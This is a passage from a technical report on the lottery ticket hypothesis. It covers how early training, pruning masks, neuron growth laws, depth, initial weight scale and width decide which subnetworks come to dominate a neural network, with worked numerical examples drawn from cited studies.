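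### A region, but not yet a solution

A full ResNet-20 is stable by step 2,000 but far from fully trained. Its test error is about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end of training and 90% for random guessing, and its weights are closer to their starting values than to their final ones. If two copies continue training from there, the distance between their final weights is more than half the distance the network's weights move over all of training. Yet any network on the line between the two is about as accurate as they are. Early training seems to determine the broad region where the network ends up, but not its exact weights.

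Frankle and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images two copies of the sparse ResNet-20 classified differently. Copies that started from step zero disagreed on about 1,100 images, half the maximum possible given their error rates. Copies that started from step 1,000 disagreed on about 350, or 21% of their maximum. So stable sparse networks learn more similar functions, but not identical ones, even after accounting for their higher accuracy.

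For the full networks, however, disagreement hardly depended on when the copies separated, and it showed no relation to the error barrier. Two full networks can lie in the same region and still make different mistakes. An early winner could exist inside the full network, since one subnetwork could go on to learn different details in each copy, but the absence of a barrier isn't enough to establish that such a winner exists.

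As in the original experiments, finding the masks required training to the end. If the winning weights were already the largest at the rewinding step, one could find the mask by deleting the smallest weights then. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this led to higher error than using a mask from the end of training. So the region may be settled early, before the sizes of the weights show which ones a later pruning will keep.

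### How a late mask helps an early network

Paul and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of how a mask from the end of training can help a network near the beginning. A network with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and deleting one weight confines training to a plane through that space. In the same way, any mask confines training to a slice of the space of all possible weights. Most slices probably miss the low-error region around a given trained network, but the slice defined by a useful mask passes through it.

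To test this, they compared the trained networks from successive rounds of pruning, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At higher sparsities, each new network was linearly connected to the previous one until pruning reached the sparsity where accuracy fell. ResNet-20 networks rewound to step 2,000 were both connected and matching, while those rewound to step zero or step 250 were neither.

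In the early rounds, deleting the smallest weights left the network inside the low-error region even without retraining. In later rounds, pruning pushed the network out of that region, and retraining brought it back. When the procedure failed, retraining no longer brought it back.

A slice might contain other low points, so we still need to explain why training finds this one. Paul and colleagues took the rewound network and, instead of pruning it, moved its weights in a random direction by the same distance that pruning would have moved them. Whenever pruning worked, the randomly shifted network also trained to the region that the unshifted one reached. So by the rewinding step, training could recover from a fairly large push, whether or not that push came from a good mask. The mask has to leave a good solution available, and the early weights already lead towards it.

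The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the final ticket recovers a solution that was present in the full network all along. Each successful round ends in the low-error region around the previous round's network, but these small moves can add up. On ImageNet, error barriers separated the earliest matching network from the last, and Paul and colleagues warn that the full network and the sparsest matching one may not be connected. In Evci and colleagues' experiments, the solution that tickets relearned also belonged to a pruned network, not the full one.

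Even with a good mask, a network still needs training. In the logical-formula networks that Bebchuk and Shavit studied, deleting weights changes the whole pattern of what a neuron responds to, and training has to rebuild a usable pattern from the remaining weights. Zhou and colleagues' work on signs suggests one way early training might improve the starting point, by giving more weights the sign they will eventually need, but the rewinding experiments don't separate the effect of the weights' signs from the effect of their sizes.

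### Why pruning works better in small steps

Paul and colleagues also explain why cutting a large share of the weights at once tends to fail. Near a trained network, they approximate the low-error region as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is long in some directions and short in others. If the loss has curvature λᵢ in direction i, and an increase in error of ε is acceptable, the region extends a distance

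rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

in that direction. Suppose D weights are left and pruning would move the network a distance R. A random slice should then pass through the region only if the fraction of weights removed, f, satisfies

f < (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

A flat direction in which the region extends 3R adds 0.9 to the sum, while a steep one in which it extends only R/3 adds 0.1. If half the directions are flat and the rest are steep, one can remove up to 50% of the weights. If only one direction in eight is flat, the limit is 20%. The real calculation is slightly more complicated because removing more weights also increases R.

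The formula predicted quite well when random pruning would work. Its limit shrank from round to round, because the region gets steeper as the network gets sparser. Removing the smallest weights did slightly better than the formula allows. Paul and colleagues traced this to small weights lying in flatter directions than random ones, which gives magnitude pruning some justification beyond the belief that big weights matter. They also reached the same sparsity in a CIFAR-100 network in 7 rounds instead of 11 by adjusting the size of each cut to stay within the region.

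Retraining between rounds of pruning is meant to produce new small weights to remove. Rewinding does this, and so does keeping the trained weights and restarting the learning-rate schedule from its high initial value. Continuing at the final low learning rate doesn't, and it fails at high sparsity. Finding a good mask therefore doesn't require returning to the early weights, though they matter when the aim is to train the sparse network from near the beginning.

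### More than one possible winner

The conjecture is that gradient descent trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but it doesn't specify whether the same starting weights always lead to the same subnetwork. The stability results suggest that they don't, except perhaps in very small networks. In every tested network larger than LeNet, two copies with identical starting weights, trained with only the order and random alteration of the images differing, ended up in regions separated by an error barrier.

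In the first copy of the six-weight example, the smallest weights are w₂ and w₃, so pruning keeps w₁, w₄, w₅ and w₆. In the second copy, it keeps w₂, w₃, w₅ and w₆. The two subnetworks are equally sparse and give identical outputs, but they have no incoming weights in common. If both train well alone, the same starting weights contain two winning tickets, and the order of the data determines which one we find.

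It also shows why a barrier is weak evidence that two networks work differently. The two copies use the same method and differ only in how their neurons are numbered. A mask from the first copy would still be wrong for the second unless it was renumbered in the same way. Whether the same subnetwork wins twice therefore depends on whether "the same" refers to the connections or to what they compute. This report has so far defined a subnetwork as a particular set of connections, so a different subnetwork can win even when the computation is the same.

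Frankle and colleagues found that, at moderate sparsity, randomly chosen subnetworks could match the full network. This held for VGG-16 as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained, and for ResNet-20 as long as more than 80% did. A VGG-16 therefore contains an enormous number of subnetworks that can match the full network, and the choice of mask starts to matter only at more extreme levels of pruning.

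The share of each layer that survives pruning seems to repeat between runs, and it may be more predictable than which connections survive. Liu and colleagues pruned VGG-16 five times with a method that removes whole channels (the outputs of individual filters), taking out 60% of them each time. The fourth layer kept all 128 of its channels every time, while the eleventh kept about 48 of 512, with a standard deviation of 3. This fits with Kuhn and colleagues' finding that, in two of their networks, shuffling a mask within each layer did little harm.

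### Picking out clean features after 5% of training

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) looked for early winners among features instead of weights. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for something recognisable. Yang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for 20,000 steps on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed.

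Yang measured each feature's quality by its purity. Of the 100 words or word pieces that activated a feature most strongly, purity is the share that belong to the most common part of speech among them. If 82 of the 100 are nouns, the purity is 0.82. Yang ranked the features by their purity at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training. At the end of training, the top tenth in this ranking had an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth 0.47.

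The right baseline for the prediction is the average final purity of all active features, not the chance level of 0.22, because picking features without looking at their early scores should yield that average. In one of the three runs, the average was 0.58, and the early ranking added roughly 0.24 to that. In another type of autoencoder, which Yang tested with a single run, the top tenth reached 0.64, compared with an average of 0.39.

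Yang connects this to a theory of when features become distinct, in which several identical bell curves with the same centre are fitted to the network's internal activity. The curves have precision β, which is higher when they are narrower, and λ is the variance of the activity in the direction where it spreads out most. The curvature of the loss for pulling the centres apart in that direction is proportional to 1 − βλ. Once β exceeds 1/λ, the curvature is negative, so even the slightest difference between the centres grows and the curves separate. Yang dates the corresponding change in the autoencoder to step 261. Before about step 200, a feature's purity did not detectably predict its final purity.

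But the ranking was far from settled at step 1,000. Its correlation with the final ranking was 0.16 at step 261, 0.41 at step 1,000, still only 0.49 at step 2,154, and 0.88 halfway through training. Most of the sorting therefore happened after the point where Yang made the prediction.

Yang calls the result a weaker analogue of the lottery ticket hypothesis because the winners become visible only after training has begun and need to keep training alongside all the other features. Nobody extracted the promising features and trained them alone. Purity is also a limited measure of success. A feature can count as a success even if it switches from responding to nouns to responding to verbs, as long as it is pure both times. Purity also tends to be higher in autoencoders with fewer features, partly because there are only 15 parts of speech to match, so Yang advises against using it to choose an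 autoencoder's size. A feature can also be very pure while contributing little to the autoencoder's output, so an early lead in purity doesn't mean that a feature has more influence than others.

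## How does gradient descent make one subnetwork grow faster than another?

A neuron affects a network's output only through the weights that carry its signal forward. In a network with more than one layer, the signal passes through several weights in a row, and each one multiplies it. This multiplication makes routes that are already strong learn faster.

### Two weights in a row

The simplest such route takes an input x, multiplies it by a weight b and then by a weight a, and outputs abx. Suppose the right answer is sx, and x² averages 1. If the loss is half the average squared error, it equals ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes the weights at the rates

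da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both weights. Each weight's rate is this error multiplied by the other weight. If s = 1, each weight grows at about 0.01 per unit of time when both are 0.01, and at about 0.1 when both are 0.1. Early growth therefore compounds, like interest, until ab gets close to s. A route with a single weight w has no such feedback. Its rate is s − w, so a tiny weight grows about as fast as a slightly larger one.

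With two weights in a row, training preserves a head start in size but magnifies a difference in usefulness (s). If two routes have the same s but start at 0.1 and 0.01, the first stays ten times as large as the second. If they start equal but have s = 2 and s = 1, the first is about 20 times as large after three units of time, provided both started small enough. With three or more weights in a row, training magnifies the head start too.

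### Utility and the growth law

A neuron usually has many incoming weights, so it has a direction as well as a size. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) extends the two-weight calculation to such neurons in two-layer networks that start with very small weights.

Write θ for all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and ‖θ‖ for their norm. Dividing θ by its norm gives θ̄, which has the same direction and a norm of 1. Let f(x; θ) be what the neuron adds to the network's output, and let r(x) be the residual, the part of the right answer that the network does not yet predict. The neuron's utility is

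U(θ̄; r) = the average over all inputs x of f(x; θ̄) · r(x).

The utility is positive if a little more of the neuron's output would reduce the error, and zero if its output is unrelated to what is missing. While the neuron is small, its norm changes at the rate

d‖θ‖/dt = η · κ · ‖θ‖^(κ−1) · U(θ̄; r).

Here η is the learning rate, which only sets the time scale. The exponent depends on κ, the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's contribution near zero. For a linear or ReLU neuron, κ is 2, because it has one layer of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. For a neuron that squares its input, κ is 3, because the incoming weights count twice. The factor ‖θ‖^(κ−1) speeds up growth as the norm increases. For the two-weight route with a = b, the utility is s/2 and κ is 2, so the norm grows at a rate of s times itself (with η = 1), as before.

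The neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to ‖θ‖^(κ−2), one power lower than the rate at which its norm grows. With κ = 2, a tiny neuron therefore turns as fast as a larger one. For example, if a neuron's weights are 0.001 and 0, adding 0.001 to the second weight turns the neuron by 45 degrees but raises its norm only from 0.001 to about 0.0014. A small neuron can turn towards a useful direction long before it is large enough to affect the output.

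With κ = 2, smaller starting weights delay a neuron's growth without slowing its turning, so turning becomes effectively instantaneous relative to that delay as the starting weights approach zero. Kunin and colleagues show that this fails for larger κ, where turning and growing slow down by the same factor. They still assume instantaneous turning for some of those networks, so their formulas there give only the earliest time at which a neuron could start growing rapidly.

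### One cycle of growth

Kunin and colleagues call a neuron dormant while its weights are near zero and active once it is large enough to affect the output. Their approximation of training repeats the following cycle:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of higher utility and slowly grows. Together the dormant neurons add almost nothing to the output, so they do not affect one another, and the loss stays nearly flat.
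2. One neuron reaches norm 1 before the others and becomes active. With κ = 2, this happens when η times twice its utility, added up over time, reaches ln(1/‖θ(0)‖), where ‖θ(0)‖ is its starting norm. A neuron can get there first by starting larger, by starting in a better direction or by having more to gain from the data.
3. The active neurons, including the new one, adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further. The loss drops sharply.
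4. The residual is now smaller and has a different shape, so the utilities of the dormant neurons change. Those neurons keep the size and direction they have already reached, and the cycle starts again.

The process ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum. Throughout, neurons affect one another only through the residual. The winner removes the error that would have made the others grow, but it doesn't shrink them, so without weight decay they can stay at their current size.

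*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations. Neurons that were inactive when the network left one plateau stayed inactive until it reached the next, and only the active neurons reduced the loss in between.

### Three neurons, two of them alike

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The network has three neurons, and each is a two-weight route with both weights equal. Neurons A and B both take x₁ as input, so B duplicates A, and neuron C takes x₂. A and C start with norm 0.01, and B starts with norm 0.001.

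At first, the residual is the whole target. The utility is 1 for A and B and ½ for C. With κ = 2 and η = 1, the norms of A and B grow as e^(2t), and the norm of C grows as e^t. A reaches norm 1 at time ln(100)/2, or about 2.3.

| Time | Norm of A | Norm of B | Norm of C | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| 2.3, as A becomes active | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 2x₁ + x₂ |
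| 2.3, after A has adjusted | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | x₂ |
| 4.6, as C becomes active | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | about x₂ |
| 4.6, after C has adjusted | 2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | about 0 |

B and C are the same size when A becomes active. Once A has learned the x₁ part, B has nothing left to correct, so its utility falls to zero and it stops growing. C's utility is still ½, so it keeps growing and takes off at time 4.6.

The table treats each adjustment as instantaneous. In the exact solution, A reaches norm 1 at time 2.4 and C at time 5.0, approximately. B also grows a little while A adjusts, because both respond to the same error. B ends with a norm of about 0.2 and supplies about 1% of the x₁ part. If B had started nearly as large as A, both would have supplied a substantial share of that part.

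For a while after the first drop, A alone reproduces everything useful that the network does. After the second drop, the network also needs C, which supplies the x₂ part. The growth law can therefore make one neuron dominant for a time and later make others grow alongside it. Whether the first neuron stays dominant depends on how much of the target it can learn.

### The case with a proof

Without the duplicate, the example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own separate route to the output. Mathematicians have proved that training adds these routes in steps. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole course of gradient flow in the limit where the initial weights shrink towards zero.

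They showed that the network jumps from one saddle to another. A saddle is a point where the loss has no slope but can still fall in some directions, and the network stays near one during each plateau. At each saddle, the network fits the data as well as it can with its active routes, subject to limits on their signs, and the other routes contribute nothing. Training ends at the point that fits the data with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which favours sparse solutions.

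When the inputs are close to uncorrelated and the true coefficients are well separated, routes activate one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest in absolute value. If the initial weights have scale α, the route with coefficient β activates at about time ln(1/α)/|β|. The times of 2.3 and 4.6 in the example follow this rule.

This is the clearest support for the idea that gradient descent can build up a sparse subnetwork inside a larger network, but it gives little support to the "well-initialized" part of Frankle and Carbin's conjecture. All the routes start at the same size, so the data alone determine the order. Pesme and Flammarion add that the result is the same if the routes start at different sizes, as long as the ratios between the starting sizes stay fixed while those sizes all shrink.

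The first winner need not last, either. In one of their examples, the right answer is −0.2x₁ + 2x₂, and the two inputs are positively correlated. The network's two coefficients move through these values:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2).

The route for x₁ activates first, with the wrong sign, because x₁ is a partial proxy for x₂. When the route for x₂ activates, the x₁ route falls back to zero and later grows again with the correct sign. It has to pass close to zero to change sign because gradient flow keeps the difference between the squares of its two weights constant. Trying to identify the winning subnetwork after the first drop in the loss would therefore select a route that is about to shrink to zero.

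Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, their cycle gives the same sequence of saddles and jump times for these networks. This limit result doesn't establish how small the weights must be in practice. Pesme and Flammarion's theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and in their experiments the match worsened rapidly after each saddle.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the proof to routes with three or more weights. They explain the order of growth as a race in which each route's speed is the strength of the correlation between its input and the target, and the distance it must cover depends on its starting weights. For a three-weight route whose weights start nearly equal, doubling their size halves the distance, which helps as much as doubling the correlation. Here the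 initial draw does affect which route wins, as the word "lottery" implies.

### What simulations add

Beyond diagonal networks, Kunin and colleagues rely partly on conjecture and simulation. For two-layer linear networks where every neuron receives every input, they conjecture that the network learns one pattern at a time, and their simulations agree well with this. One can mix the hidden neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the network's output, so the theory has to track the growth of combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. A winning pattern can be spread over the whole hidden layer, in which case selecting a subset of neurons would not isolate it.

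They also simulated a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without its usual nonlinear steps. It learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples given in its input. Each of its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different positions, behaved like a neuron with κ = 3. The heads learned the main directions of variation in the inputs one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

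Kunin and colleagues' nonlinear example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The network had 18 hidden neurons and the clock had 20 positions. The code for each number combined three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A neuron's greatest possible utility rises with the cube of a wave's strength, so the maximum utilities for the three waves were in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its neurons split into groups with one frequency each. By their formula, learning the first wave removes about 76% of the initial loss.

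In this network, the subnetwork that outgrows the others is a group of neurons. Kunin and colleagues proved which directions maximise utility, but they assumed that a whole group becomes active at once. They also showed that six neurons are enough for the best possible fit to one frequency.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses neurons that start with a mixture of frequencies. Within a neuron, each frequency grows without affecting the others, and the random starting weights determine which one comes to dominate. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, although the tickets are frequencies inside a neuron rather than sets of connections.

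*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to other operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as rotating and reflecting a triangle. Such a collection of operations is called a group, and its basic components, called irreducible representations, correspond to the clock's frequencies. Two-layer networks learned these components one at a time, in an order that depended on how strongly each component appeared in the input code and how many dimensions it had. Components with fewer dimensions had an advantage, which increased with the length of the sequence.

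This extension also assumes that the neurons in a group activate together and stay aligned with their component while they adjust. Marchetti and colleagues observed this alignment in experiments but didn't prove it. They also gave each neuron its own learning rate. For deeper networks, they constructed efficient solutions but didn't prove that gradient descent finds them.

All these results are for networks trained on squared error from small initial weights, and the account of how training proceeds covers only two-layer networks and the deeper diagonal ones. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves often show no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps. This would reconcile the theory with the smooth curves but make it harder to test.

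Small initial weights don't guarantee that features grow one at a time. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. When its weights are near zero, such a network is almost linear, so at first it responds only to the overall linear relationship between the inputs and the target. If the target contains several features, they all contribute to this one signal, and they grow together in fixed proportions as the loss drops from its first plateau.

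### Weights that many paths share

In a deeper network, many paths from input to output can share a weight. In the six-weight network from earlier, w₅ lies on two paths, one from x₁ and one from x₂, while w₁ lies on only one. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out how this sharing affects growth.

In linear networks with switches that turn parts of the network on or off for each example, the rate of change of a set of weights is a sum over all the paths that run through it. Each path contributes the product of the other weights along it and the error that it could still correct. That error is the correlation between the path's input and the target, minus what all the paths to the same output already supply.

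Other things being equal, paths whose inputs correlate more strongly with the target therefore learn faster, as in the two-weight route. Weights that lie on many paths also learn faster, because more terms add to their rate of change.

In Saxe and colleagues' main experiment, a network has seven banks of inputs and seven banks of outputs, with shared hidden layers between them. For each example, switches connect one input bank to one output bank, and the required answer is the same for every connection. They trained each input bank with four of the output banks, which covered 28 of the 49 possible routes. Each input bank's weights received updates from four routes, while the shared weights in the middle received updates from all 28. The middle weights grew to about √7, or 2.6, times the size of the others. After training, the network also gave the right answers on the 21 routes left out of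 training.

A network could fit the training data equally well with separate hidden weights for each route, but it would not generalize to untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues explain that shared weights dominate because they learn faster. With ten input and ten output banks and all 100 routes trained, their equations give the middle weights a speed factor of 1 if every route shares them and 0.01 if each route has its own. For the outer weights, the factors are 0.1 in the shared arrangement and 0.01 in the separate one. If one network contains both arrangements, the shared one should reduce the error first and leave little for the separate one to learn, as A did to B.

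The advantage of sharing shrinks when training covers fewer routes. In simulations, the shared solution reliably dominated only once training covered about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In both settings, networks that started with large weights still fitted the trained routes but failed on the others.

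This mechanism favours reuse, so a shared pathway can outgrow the others because many different examples strengthen it, even if its random starting weights were nothing special. The theory takes the switches as given and doesn't explain how a network would learn them. Its exact solutions need specially arranged starting weights, though simulations from small random weights followed them closely. Saxe and colleagues calculated the speeds of the shared and separate arrangements one at a time, then inferred what would happen if one network contained both.

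### The gap between paths and pruned weights

These theories describe neurons and paths, whereas magnitude pruning keeps scattered individual weights. But in a diagonal network each path has its own weights, so pruning the smallest weights after training would remove the inactive paths and leave the active ones.

Pruning an ordinary network removes individual weights from neurons throughout it, and Frankle and Carbin's MNIST tickets were thinned versions of the whole network. The growth law might explain some of this thinning. As a neuron turns towards a useful direction, its weights from uninformative inputs, such as pixels at the edge of the image, should become small compared with the rest. But the law doesn't predict what happens when one removes those weights, resets the others and trains again.

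*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) tries to connect masks with stepwise growth in deep linear networks. It considers an algorithm that alternates between training under a fixed mask and changing the mask so that the next pattern can grow. Under several assumptions, the algorithm passes close to the same sequence of saddles as training the full network. One assumption is that a sparse set of weights can represent the solution at each saddle, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training of the full network would concentrate its solution in such a set.

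## When does one subnetwork take over instead of many sharing the work?

When a neuron becomes active, it removes part of the error that was making other neurons grow. If the others are still tiny then, it may do the work alone, but if they are nearly as large, they share it. The outcome depends on the size of the starting weights, the number of layers and neurons, and how much the neurons' contributions overlap.

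### How a small advantage grows

The exponent κ in the growth law is the number of weights multiplied together in a neuron's contribution, and it largely determines how far apart two neurons with similar utilities grow. Suppose two neurons start with norm 0.001 and have constant utilities, with the rival's utility at 90% of the leader's. If κ is 2, both norms grow exponentially. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold to norm 1, the rival has grown by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500, so its norm is 0.50.

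If κ is 3, the reciprocal of each norm falls at a constant rate. Both reciprocals start at 1,000. By the time the leader's has fallen to 1, the rival's has fallen 90% as far, to about 101, so the rival's norm is only about 0.01.

| Rival's utility, relative to the leader's | Rival's norm, κ = 2 | Rival's output, κ = 2 | Rival's norm, κ = 3 | Rival's output, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
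| 99% | 0.93 | 87% | 0.09 | 0.08% |

The output columns compare the rival's output with that of a leader of norm 1, assuming the two would have equal outputs at equal norms. A neuron's output scales with its norm to the power κ, so the rival is further behind in output than in norm.

The gap widens as the starting weights shrink, but very slowly when κ = 2. Both neurons would have to start with norm 10⁻²⁰ for the rival with 90% of the leader's utility to have norm 0.01 when the leader reaches 1. With κ = 3, a starting norm of 0.001 is enough.

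Now suppose the utilities are equal and the leader starts 10% larger. With κ = 2, it stays 10% larger. With κ = 3, it is about a hundred times as large as the rival when it reaches norm 1. If the two neurons are exact duplicates, the same error drives both throughout training, so these results are permanent. With κ = 2, the leader supplies 55% of their joint output and the rival 45%. With κ = 3, the difference between the reciprocals of their norms stays at 100, so the rival's norm never exceeds 0.01.

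Random starting weights rarely give a neuron much of a lead in size. If a neuron has 784 incoming weights drawn from the same normal distribution, their norm typically differs from the average by only about 2.5%. With κ = 2, that is too little for one of several duplicates to take over, so any advantage has to come from the neuron's direction. With κ = 3, however, a 2.5% lead grows to roughly 26-fold.

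These figures don't account for changes in a neuron's direction. In the growth law that Kunin and colleagues derived, a neuron's utility changes with its direction, so a neuron that leads early may fall behind one that reaches a better direction.

### More layers make the race less equal

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved that a similar contrast holds for a simple linear model. Each input's coefficient is its own weight w raised to the power N, the number of layers. While w is small, it grows at a rate proportional to w^(N−1), so N corresponds to κ. All the coefficients start at the same small value, and each has its own target.

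Gissin and colleagues call learning incremental if the coefficient with the larger target almost reaches it before the other has moved much. With one layer, this never happens, because all the coefficients approach their targets at the same relative speed. With more layers, it depends on the starting value. For example, suppose the smaller target is 1, and we require the leading coefficient to cover 90% of its target before the other reaches 10%. Solving the model's equation gives the largest starting coefficient that works:

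| Larger target | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00009 |

For the closer pair of targets, each weight in a two-layer network would have to start at about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is smaller than in any ordinary network. With three layers, each weight would have to start at 0.045, which is a normal starting value.

Gissin and colleagues proved the general rule behind these numbers. As the targets get closer together, the required starting value shrinks exponentially in two-layer networks. In deeper networks it shrinks only as a power of the gap between targets, roughly the cube with three layers and the square with four. They conclude that incremental learning is possible in shallow models but hard to see in practice. In their experiments, linear networks with three or four layers learned the larger values first and reached sparse solutions.

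The model gives each input a separate route, so it doesn't show what happens when routes share weights. Rawal and DeWeese's results show that depth doesn't always separate features in nonlinear networks.

### Large starting weights spread the work

In the cases so far, each neuron had to grow many times over before it affected the output. If the weights start large, tiny changes to many of them can be enough to fit the data. This is called lazy training, and in it the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights.

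*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the scale of the starting weights controls the transition between lazy training (the "kernel" regime) and the "rich" regime, where starting from small weights can favour sparse solutions. The paper analysed this transition in detail for a family of simple linear networks and also reported it in experiments with nonlinear ones.

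For the earlier target 2x₁ + x₂, suppose each input has one route with two weights that both start at 10, and we subtract the network's starting output so that its output begins at zero. The first route only has to raise each weight by about 0.1 to supply 2x₁, and the second by about 0.05 to supply x₂. Because the weights hardly change, neither route speeds up as it learns, and both are half finished at the same moment. In contrast, when the routes started at 0.01, the x₁ route finished before the x₂ route had contributed anything noticeable.

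Lazy training also limits the effect of a head start. If two three-weight routes serve the same input and one starts with weights 10% larger, lazy training makes the larger route contribute about 46% more to the answer than the other, because how fast a route's output changes depends on the fourth power of its weights. With small initial weights, the same 10% lead would produce a hundredfold difference in norm and a millionfold difference in output.

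A few routes could still produce most of the learned change in a lazy network if they started much larger than the rest. But the random initialization would then explain their dominance better than training would.

### Width as a number of draws

In Frankle and Carbin's view, each extra neuron gives a large network another chance of containing one that starts well placed. If each neuron independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting well placed, a layer of 1,000 neurons includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. With 5,000 neurons, the probability is 99.3%.

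But the probability of having two or more well-placed neurons also rises, from 26% to 96%. Greater width therefore makes a well-placed neuron more likely, but doesn't ensure that there is only one. Whether these neurons then share the work depends on the conditions already described.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* using sparse parity, the type of puzzle that Merrill and colleagues used. The puzzle is like a lamp with n switches, only k of which work. Flipping any working switch always turns the lamp on or off. The network is trained on examples to predict from the switch positions whether the lamp is on. This is hard because the positions of fewer than k working switches reveal nothing about the lamp, so finding only some of them doesn't improve the network's predictions.

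If three of 200 switches work, there are about 1.3 million possible sets of working switches. Edelman and colleagues proved a lower limit on the resources that gradient descent needs when its slopes contain worst-case errors. Roughly, the product of the numbers of weights, training steps and examples must exceed half the number of possible sets times the desired probability of success. The limit therefore allows a network to make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another.

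They then proved that making the network wider can reduce the data it needs. In their construction, each neuron starts with s incoming weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, though training can change all of them. A neuron is lucky if its s connections include every working switch. With 100 switches, four of them working, and s = 25, about one neuron in 310 is lucky. The number of examples needed to identify the working switches grows as s^(k−1), where k is the number of working switches, so a lucky neuron needs about 1/64 as many examples as a neuron connected to all 100 switches. A smaller s makes lucky neurons rarer but reduces the number of examples they need.

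When neurons start with fewer connections than there are working switches, the proof covers only the first step of gradient descent. It shows that the network then contains a subnetwork that approximately computes the answer, but not that the full network comes to depend on that subnetwork. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that the full network goes on to learn the task as weight decay removes the irrelevant weights.

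They also trained about 200,000 networks, 50 for each combination of settings, with layers of 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to 1 million training examples. They counted a run as successful if test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. Widening the network never reduced the success rate by more than chance could explain, and for some dataset sizes it raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Wider networks also needed less data and fewer steps. But more data sometimes made success less likely, and they didn't explain why. In preliminary tests, the dataset sizes at which this happened depended on the strength of weight decay.

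To look for winning neurons directly, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on a puzzle with 50 switches, five of which worked. Each neuron started with two nonzero incoming weights. They kept the five neurons with the largest final norms, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone, using several random orders of the data. The small network's test error was high at first but fell quickly, unlike that of most randomly initialised networks of the same size.

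The five neurons were therefore lucky in how well they could learn, not in what they already computed. Each neuron had under a 1% chance of starting with both connections leading to working switches, so a network of 100 neurons would contain about 0.8 such neurons on average. Most of the five winners probably started with one useful connection or none. The experiment didn't measure how well the full network performed without them, so it gives more direct evidence that a winning ticket existed than that it dominated training.

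Edelman and colleagues contrast this use of width with lazy training, in which the network can only reweight the features its starting weights provide, and extra neurons don't help it select better ones. Earlier work they cite shows that such a network needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as n^k to learn sparse parity accurately, no matter how wide it is or how long it trains. With 200 switches, three of which work, n^k is 200^3, or 8 million.

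Edelman and colleagues' proofs assume the special sparse starting weights, but ordinary dense starting weights gave qualitatively similar results in their experiments. Accuracy also rose almost steadily with width on 16 classification tasks with real data, such as credit records and house prices. They suggest that a parallel search for lucky neurons may also occur in these networks, but they didn't isolate winning neurons in them.

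### Why the losers stop

In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron B stopped growing because it duplicated A, while C, which didn't, continued.

Most competing routes partly overlap in what they can fit. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Before training, each input's average product with the error is 1.9. If the route for x₁ learns first, it can fit most of the target because x₁ partly stands in for x₂. The average product of x₂ with the remaining error is then 0.19, so the route for x₂ keeps growing, but at a tenth of its earlier relative speed. Learning the remaining contribution from x₂ would still reduce the squared error, so a network with enough training time will eventually add it.

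In classification, a useful feature can lose its training signal even when it isn't redundant. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, whose slope with respect to the network's output is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answers. With two classes, an example contributes about 75 times as much to this slope when the network gives the right answer a probability of 50% as when it gives it 99.3%. If one feature is enough to classify every training example confidently, little signal remains to strengthen the others.

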